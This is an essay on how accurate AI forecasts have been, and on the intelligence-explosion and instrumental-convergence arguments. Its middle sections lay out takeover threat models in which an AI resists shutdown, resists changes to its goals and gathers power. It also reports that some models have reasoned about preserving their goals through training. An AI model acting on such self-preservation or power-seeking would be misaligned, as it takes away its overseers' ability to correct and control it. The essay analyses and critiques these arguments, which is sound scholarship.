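The enthusiasts' forecasts were close on most benchmarks, too low on hacking and somewhat too high on software repairs. Their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2 to about 25 per cent. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the eventual result and those made afterwards were slightly too high, so the errors largely cancelled out.

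The FrontierMath forecast covered only 2025, and its accuracy that year gave little idea of how fast scores would rise next. When the benchmark's hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on that tier.

The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the correct figure. Only 58 per cent of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70 to 87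 per cent of the benchmark ranges.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they weren't more accurate. Their scores averaged –0.01 and the others' averaged 0.06, with individual scores ranging from about –6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a difference at least as large as the one between their averages would appear by chance about four times in ten.

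### Forecasts soon out of date

In a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

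A reader pointed out that the problem set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four previous leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, five successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 62 per cent. But forecasters were predicting the best score that any model would reach, so they should have allowed for lucky scores.

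In spring 2026, AI nearly reached the levels forecast for the end of the year before the survey collecting those forecasts had closed. METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's forecast and less than half an hour short of the other two.

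Superforecasters may also have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in another wave of the panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028. By July 2026 the institute reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024 and has stayed fixed while AI systems improved. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' services. The 2028 forecast could also still prove about right, because it was about AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them.

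Even some of the best forecasters were too cautious about 2026. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year. She gave half of them an 80 per cent chance each and the other half 20 per cent. People whose views she respected told her that her forecasts were probably too bullish. She checked them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Several AI systems had already got a perfect score at that summer's mathematical olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But no system had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether any could run a child's birthday party.

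### Why public predictions look worse

Individual predictions in the press and on social media give almost the opposite impression. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about that year and finds one correct, one partly correct and ten wrong or probably wrong. In nine of those ten, the predictor had expected too much. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single person. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. One forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics.

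Some of these predictions were about a year early, compared with decades for Simon's. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and in November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. Armstrong and Sotala had used that hypothesis in 2012 to illustrate how hard it is to predict breakthroughs that depend on new insight.

Taylor warns that people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. The same selection effect may have made the founders' optimism look typical. The form of the predictions adds to the problem because nobody marks forecasters down for striking events they failed to list, as with the military forecasts for 2020. A forecast of a benchmark score can be too high or too low, so it is a fairer test of whether someone leans towards optimism.

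*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual State of AI Report, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 year-ahead predictions of its own that the report has graded since 2018. The research predictions did slightly better than the others (10 hits out of 18, compared with 23 out of 51), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the predictions name something that will happen, so the misses can't show whether the report also underestimated anything.

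### How have the sceptics done?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's language models, made 25 predictions for 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" means 90 per cent, he should have expected about 15 to be correct, so by his own count he was well calibrated.

Marcus's predictions were also fairly safe. He predicted, for example, that AGI would not arrive that year, that models would keep making things up, and that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce. Still, Musk and others were publicly predicting the opposite, and Marcus was right to disagree.

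Marcus did worse on less predictable questions. In his *Review of past predictions*, he admits he was "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum. He also admits that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared. He predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble. Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation in November 2026 counts against this, but Marcus had allowed for valuations to rise before they fell, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. His view that larger models were bringing diminishing returns looks weaker after a year of such large advances in AI mathematics, though he could reply that the newer systems do more than scale up old ones.

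Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to break even on average (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, but the bet is still open.

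The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a more systematic record. On 1 January 2018 he made dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. For example, he had expected people to be using conversational agents with good long-term memory by 2025, but judged that they weren't. He foresaw that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already in print, but not that it would be large language models.

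Brooks grades his own predictions, and many of them take the form "no earlier than 2030", which is wrong only if the event happens sooner. He also knows robotics best, and progress there has been slower than in mathematics or programming. His record is good evidence that people overestimate robots, but much weaker evidence that they overestimate AI in general.

### Scores, sales, harm and alarm

Whether forecasts about AI are too high or too low depends a good deal on the type of question. Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's performance on tests with clear answers. The enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey were more accurate than most, and even they didn't consistently overestimate it.

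Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that on an earlier set of 69 questions, the Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic measures were also slightly too high, though the error was small enough to be chance. Prieto warns that some of these measures had little to do with AI progress, such as one concerning supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

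Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025, while several industry leaders overestimated how much work AI agents would take over that year. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent that spent 14 minutes trying to choose an option from a menu on a property website. People may start paying for a tool long before it can replace anyone, so revenue and job losses need separate forecasts.

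The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median participant gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised both. But participants gave only a 30 per cent chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. Many had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training much useful help with such weapons.

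Forecasters have tended to predict too much damage from AI. Early in 2025, Brundage expected that AI would become capable that year of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor judged this probably false. Marcus overestimated the damage from misinformation, though he correctly predicted that someone would die in connection with a chatbot. Dangerous abilities may therefore arrive sooner than forecasters expect, while large disasters may happen later than they expect. However, there are only a few cases, and a long period without a disaster is compatible with a small yearly chance of catastrophe.

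**Public reaction.** Participants in the AI Digest survey expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by roughly half. Epoch AI's analyst remarks that economists often accuse him of overestimating the importance of his own technology, and that this looks like an example. People who think about AI every day could easily overestimate how much everyone else does. But many participants may have chosen 2 per cent because it is a small round number, and even that share would not have amounted to mass alarm. Public concern may also have risen a year later than they forecast, since the State of AI Report found that opposition to data centres had become a campaign issue by autumn 2026.

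General techno-optimism would explain why forecasters expected too much of AI agents, but not why they underestimated benchmark scores and revenue. The error about public concern fits a selection effect better, because people who chose to follow AI closely were guessing how much it mattered to people who hadn't.

### From next year's score to the end of the century

People who forecast benchmarks well may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. The tournament found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on extinction, and Levermore cautions that accuracy about nearby milestones may not carry over to distant ones.

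A successful forecast can support one view of the future over another only if the two views led to different predictions. Suppose one person expects AGI by 2035 and another not before 2060, but both gave AI a 40 per cent chance of reaching a benchmark score that it then reached. The result is no reason to favour either view. If the first person had given it 60 per cent and the second 40, someone who initially thought them equally likely to be right should now favour the first, but only by 60 to 40.

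People with very different timelines often agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores indicate progress towards human-level AI.

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. RE-Bench gives a model a single research problem with quick feedback, whereas an engineer at an AI company may have to change one part of an enormous program while colleagues change others. Cotra's forecasts show a similar contrast between olympiad problems and the messier work of organizing a wedding. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

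Researchers disagree about how far a near-term surprise should change a long-term forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a safety researcher surprised by AI's progress in software raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 to just under 30 per cent. Cotra was reluctant to raise her estimates automatically, because she had chosen her milestones partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

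Redwood's researcher has good reason to update their forecast, because software is a large part of AI research and faster progress in software brings the automation of that research closer. But this evidence is much less relevant to whether AI systems will seek power or whether governments will control them. Even ten years of correct predictions on every benchmark would not give a forecaster a track record on those questions.

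The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts, who thought it nine times as likely, but if he hasn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, because both groups expected that outcome, superforecasters at 99 per cent and experts at 91 per cent.

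## Does a preference for abstract argument distort AI scenarios?

Those who claim that AI will rapidly improve itself, or try to take control from people, rely mostly on abstract argument because they have no track record to go on. They imagine a simplified agent or economy, work out what it would do, and conclude that the real world will do something similar. Economists reason this way when they predict that a sugar tax will cut sales of fizzy drinks, on the assumption that shoppers like to save money. The prediction works if what the model leaves out, such as habit, makes little difference.

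A preference for abstract argument would bias the field if its members trusted such arguments too much and most of the arguments led to similar conclusions. The two arguments that have most shaped AI scenarios are about how fast AI could improve and what it would try to do.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published the argument about speed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

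1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design even better ones, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. But his argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen or how far it would go. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take longer to design. An explosion follows only if we also assume that AI's ability to do research grows faster than the research gets harder.

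A simple model shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of its ability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research it can do in a year. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long (1.5 / 2). Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, then take about 3.8 years, and in this model AI's ability becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, ten doublings take 113 years.

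Economists summarise the difference as r = λ / β, where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. If λ is 1, r is about 1.7 in the first case above and 0.6 in the second. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites research on ordinary software which found that r may be high enough for an explosion, though the evidence is inconclusive. Yudkowsky, who has done as much as almost anyone to spread Good's argument, also treats the returns on self-improvement as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

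### Thorstad's case against it

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that philosophers have given far too little evidence for this missing premise. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supported the model by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, but the effort needed to keep chips improving at a steady rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

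Growth that seems to be accelerating without limit often slows down. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the population is now a little over 8 billion. Thorstad expects AI research to slow down too, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

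The history of computer chips also gives the other side some support. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before (18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15). In the simple model, growth accelerates as long as that increase is below 100 per cent. Research can get harder and still speed up if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and AI might provide those researchers.

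But a computer with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence rose in line with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. This objection damages Good's argument more, but its strength depends on the units used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. There is no agreed unit for intelligence, so it is hard to say whether it is growing exponentially.

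Simple models also leave out delays and bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this formally, with growth depending on the slower of two rates, how fast AI gets more out of its computing power and how fast it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Computing power may be the bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that if researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, adding AI researchers eventually achieves little.

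*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that even enormous gains don't produce infinite growth unless the time between generations shrinks fast enough. For example, if every new model needs at least a month of training and testing, there can be at most 120 generations in ten years, however much each improves on the last.

These objections work well against a takeoff within days and against infinite growth, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion about the philosophers' criticism. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety in a short time.

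Evidence from real systems has only recently become relevant. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that sixty years had produced no support for Good's idea, because attempts at self-improvement plateaued after one or two cycles. Since then, AI has taken on a growing share of AI development, so Good was right that machines would help design machines. It is still uncertain whether each improvement will speed up the next, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a few generations don't show that acceleration will last.

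### Different goals, similar means

The argument about what AI would try to do comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and from Bostrom. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevent it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a more careful version, which runs roughly as follows:

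1. An AI has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, that takes time to achieve.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. It is intelligent enough to work this out.
4. Whatever its goal is, it therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, resist changes to the goal and gather resources.

Bostrom called this **instrumental convergence**. (In Field's survey, 63 per cent of AI experts had at most heard of the term.) The idea doesn't require the AI to fear death or enjoy power. Bostrom compares it to filing a tax return. Few people feel any drive to file one, but doing so helps them avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

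The argument becomes alarming when combined with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might then be to calculate the digits of pi. It would have a use for every computer on Earth and a reason to get rid of anyone who might turn it off.

Even a modest goal can have this result. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can become slightly more confident that it succeeded by counting them again, then use more resources to check the count, and so on forever. This follows if the machine always picks the action with the highest expected success and has no other goal. Most of the danger in this example comes from these idealised assumptions, since a person would soon stop counting, and so would a system that had learned to finish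 a job and move on.

Bostrom includes several qualifications that popular versions of the argument often omit. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it. If it faces rivals of similar power, or can't obtain resources easily, trying to gather more may not be worthwhile. And the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

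The classic picture of an AI takeover therefore requires an agent without serious rivals, and in Bostrom's later book an intelligence explosion produces one. Thorstad points out that if AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to respond. Newer arguments for existential risk are meant to work without the explosion, but they then need to explain how an AI with less extraordinary abilities could overpower everyone else.

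In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and try to put them into mathematical form. Doing so can show whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether an AI that people actually train will satisfy those premises.

### Ideal agents and trained systems

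Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that these arguments deserved the trust people placed in them. His 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* made a case for "measured skepticism". According to the Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thinks most arguments for an accidental catastrophe rely on toy thought experiments and fuzzy concepts such as "goals" and "general intelligence". A chess program has a clear goal, but it is much less obvious what goal a language model has after learning first to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of.

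McLean found that nine of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. One of them, Alex Turner, objected to Bostrom's warning that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some actions more than others, produces machines that try to maximise their reward. Turner thinks this may happen in some systems but isn't inherent to the method. Another, Jamie Bernardi, said that today's AI gets its capabilities from huge amounts of training data, so an AI that seeks power may have learned to do so from people rather than deduced that power is useful.

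One answer is that AI companies have since made their systems more like the agents in the theory. Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training, and models now work for hours towards a goal someone has set. Customers want AI that gets things done, so companies have a commercial reason to build such systems.

*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* is favorable to the talk but says the main problem was a lack of good critics. Prominent machine-learning researchers found the arguments so obviously wrong that they didn't think it worth explaining why. If so, their silence is only weak evidence against the arguments. But it also means that the arguments had not survived much expert scrutiny, so their supporters should have been less confident.

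In 2012, Bostrom argued that intelligent agents would have a reason to preserve their goals. Some models in 2025 and 2026 have reasoned about how to preserve theirs through training, but they do so only sometimes, whereas Omohundro expected such tendencies in almost all sufficiently advanced systems. Today's models may not be advanced enough, or their training may have suppressed the behaviour. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute. Models have also been trained on a great deal of human writing about self-preservation, probably including Omohundro's and Bostrom's, and may be imitating it.

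Another part of the theory fitted language models badly. Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values and dispositions. But language models picked up human concepts, manners and moral norms from text far more readily than the early arguments suggested. Defenders of the theory reply that an AI can understand human values without caring about them, just as a con artist can understand honesty. That is true, and the danger remains, but designers have much more to work with when a machine already understands what people mean by "harm".

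### Six steps at 80 per cent

Even when every step in an argument is plausible, the conclusion may not be. Consider a six-step argument for an AI catastrophe:

1. Somebody builds AGI.
2. It pursues long-term goals.
3. Those goals conflict with ours.
4. It seeks power in order to achieve them.
5. People fail to stop it.
6. The damage is permanent.

If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Someone who finds each step convincing could easily think the conclusion is about 80 per cent likely. For the conclusion to be that likely, each step would need a probability of about 96 per cent.

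Small errors in estimating each step of an argument compound. If an argument has six steps and each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 12 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is 53 per cent. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, objects to estimates that put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 as high as 80 per cent, partly because long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts increase uncertainty. Sempere still thinks the risk is important, but believes something has gone wrong when people regard catastrophe as all but assured.

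One reply is that the steps are often correlated, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low an answer. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that powerful AI is inherently hard to control. Each step is 95 per cent likely if it is, and 45 per cent likely if it isn't. Averaged over both cases, each step is still 80 per cent likely, but the chance of all six is now 52 per cent (0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶), twice the earlier figure.

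There may also be several routes to the same outcome. Three independent routes, each with a 26 per cent chance, give a 60 per cent chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. But if the routes share their first three steps, the figure drops to 45 per cent, because a failure in any of those steps blocks all three routes. People may have several independent ways to prevent a disaster, and an estimate should include those too.

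Multiplying probabilities can also mislead sceptics. Anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument for it into enough steps and giving each a plausible-looking probability of 80 per cent. The view that AI will turn out fine also depends on several things going right, though people who hold it rarely list them.

These mistakes would skew the field's estimates in one direction if people who enjoy long arguments were more likely both to join the field and to forget to multiply the probabilities of the steps. The worried participants in the eight-week debate of 2023 trusted multi-step arguments more than the sceptics did, but that doesn't show that they handled the probabilities badly. Their median estimate of 20 to 25 per cent is close to the 26 per cent that six steps, each 80 per cent likely, would give.

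### Was there anything else to study?

Before about 2020 there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so the field's early reliance on theory may have had little to do with a preference for abstract argument. Evan Hubinger, another researcher McLean interviewed, defended MIRI's theoretical work on these grounds. He said that theory had been the best option at the time, and that the best work is now empirical because the models are so much smarter.

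Much of the field seems to have reached the same conclusion, judging by the low rank of theoretical work in AE Studio's survey. Researchers now test even Good's idea. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how it went from philosophical speculation to an active research priority, with benchmarks that measure how well AI can do machine-learning research. If a love of abstraction had been the main reason for the early arguments, the arrival of capable models should have made less difference.

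The change could also have come from new recruits with different tastes, while the original theorists carried on as before. And researchers had been training game-playing agents by reinforcement learning for years before 2020, and could have used them to test some claims about goals. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told McLean that people in AI safety had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they happened to enjoy. That is a critic's impression, but enjoyment very likely played some part in what people chose to work on.

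Reasoning from existing systems can also mislead. Daniel Filan reminded McLean that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that breakthrough excited everyone. Filan suspected that people were making the same mistake with language models. People who distrust theory still have to make assumptions about future systems, and they usually assume those systems will resemble current ones.

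If abstract argument does bias the field, it probably affects how fast and how drastically people expect AI to change the world more than whether they expect the change to be good. I. J. Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The young Yudkowsky, whom Thorstad quotes, called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". He later turned from hope to alarm, but he still expected an intelligence explosion.

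## Would more knowledge of history improve the forecasts?

People who distrust abstract arguments about AI often say that forecasters should learn more history. They think people trained in engineering or philosophy pay too much attention to invention and too little to adoption and politics, which determine when an invention changes people's lives. They also suspect these forecasters of choosing historical comparisons to suit forecasts they have already made. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make the complaint more sharply in *AI as Social Technology*, tracing today's debates about AI to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's, and calling it a scandal that this old dream still shapes them.

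There is some evidence that forecasters predict inventions better than their effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published an account of how AI might develop up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say that his social ones mostly pointed the wrong way. Kokotajlo has conceded the point about his social predictions. Wise found the same contrast in American predictions from 1890 to 1940.

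Historians would not necessarily have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on history, yet they think no one can predict AI's social effects even three to five years ahead.

### The history forecasters already use

Some AI forecasters use a lot of history. In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a mathematical model to estimates of the world's economic output since 10,000 BCE. Growth had sped up so much over that period that the model projected infinite economic output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, but he thought the long record should make people less sure that growth will stay steady.

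The early figures are unreliable. Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BCE, so researchers estimate the population and multiply it by a guess at average income, and any error in the population estimate carries over to the output figure. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data might fit separate jumps, one from farming and one from industry, as well as a single long acceleration. In his 2023 article *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticised economists in general for relying on such numbers.

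By 2020, AI Impacts had found ten clear cases of a technology suddenly jumping at least a century ahead of its previous trend. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4.4 tonnes and released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than 3,000 times as much per tonne. But the researchers looked where they thought jumps were likely, so the ten cases show that jumps happen but not how often.

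People in the field also use nuclear weapons as a model for politics. Grace wrote a case study for MIRI about the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried in the 1930s to keep research on chain reactions secret. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The Industrial Revolution is another favourite comparison, and forecasters can find a hopeful, slow or grim precedent in it by choosing different decades. It eventually made most people in industrial countries much richer. But *A New Industrial Revolution?* (IMF, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, and Robert Allen, who found that British wages stagnated until the mid-nineteenth century while output per worker rose.

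Historians have seldom directly assessed how the AI field uses history. Guinnane's criticism suggests that they would object less to its interest in the past than to its confidence in the numbers. Lee Vinsel, who studies how people use technology, raised a different objection in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), telling a meeting of historians that the ideas of Silicon Valley's elites get far too much attention compared with what happens in ordinary workplaces and homes.

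### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main history-based alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. By calling AI normal, they mean that it will change society as those did, over decades and through the choices of people and institutions, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

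Their argument divides technological change into four stages:

1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. Adoption happens when people and firms decide to use the products.
4. Diffusion happens when organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and the early stages depend on lessons from the later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo took some twenty years to develop its self-driving cars because it had to test each version on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds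 of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This is consistent, but it means that even years of surprising benchmark scores can't count against them. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think it depends on choices that people haven't made yet. Critics can fairly complain that their view is harder to prove wrong than AI 2027.

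### Forty years to electrify a factory

The best historical support for the essay comes from the economic historian Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), which compares computers with electric power. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to a retelling of David's case on the history website HNN, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

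The layout of factories explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and placed machines wherever the shafts could reach them. At first, many kept this layout and added electric motors, each turning a section of shaft for a group of machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers moved from shafts and belts to a separate motor for each machine between 1880 and 1930.

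That last step made it worth redesigning the whole building. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be light and single-storey, with machines placed in the order of the work. Workers could also repair or rearrange one department without stopping the others.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that American factories increased their output relative to the labour and capital they used by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 to nearly 80 per cent over the same decade.

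The timing depended on economics and politics as well as technology. Old factories still worked, so replacing them didn't pay until the investment boom of the 1920s. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–17, partly because political changes had freed power companies from town governments and let them build regional networks. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so managers had more reason to use labour efficiently.

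This case supports the complaint about adoption and politics. An engineer in 1890 who understood motors perfectly could not have predicted the 1920s boom from that knowledge alone, because the boom depended partly on immigration law.

Historians are still working out what electricity did to individual factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out that the destruction of census records made this hard to measure, and fills part of the gap with reports from North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. David himself warned against taking the comparison between electrification and computers too literally, but other economic historians now apply it to AI, including Brad DeLong in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*.

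### Is AI like electricity?

Most replies to Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI differs from electricity because a sufficiently capable AI might adapt to a job without anyone reorganising the work, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. If a few firms become much more productive this way, their rivals will have to follow or go out of business. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If so, past technologies are a poor guide, because each of them left people with work that only people could do.

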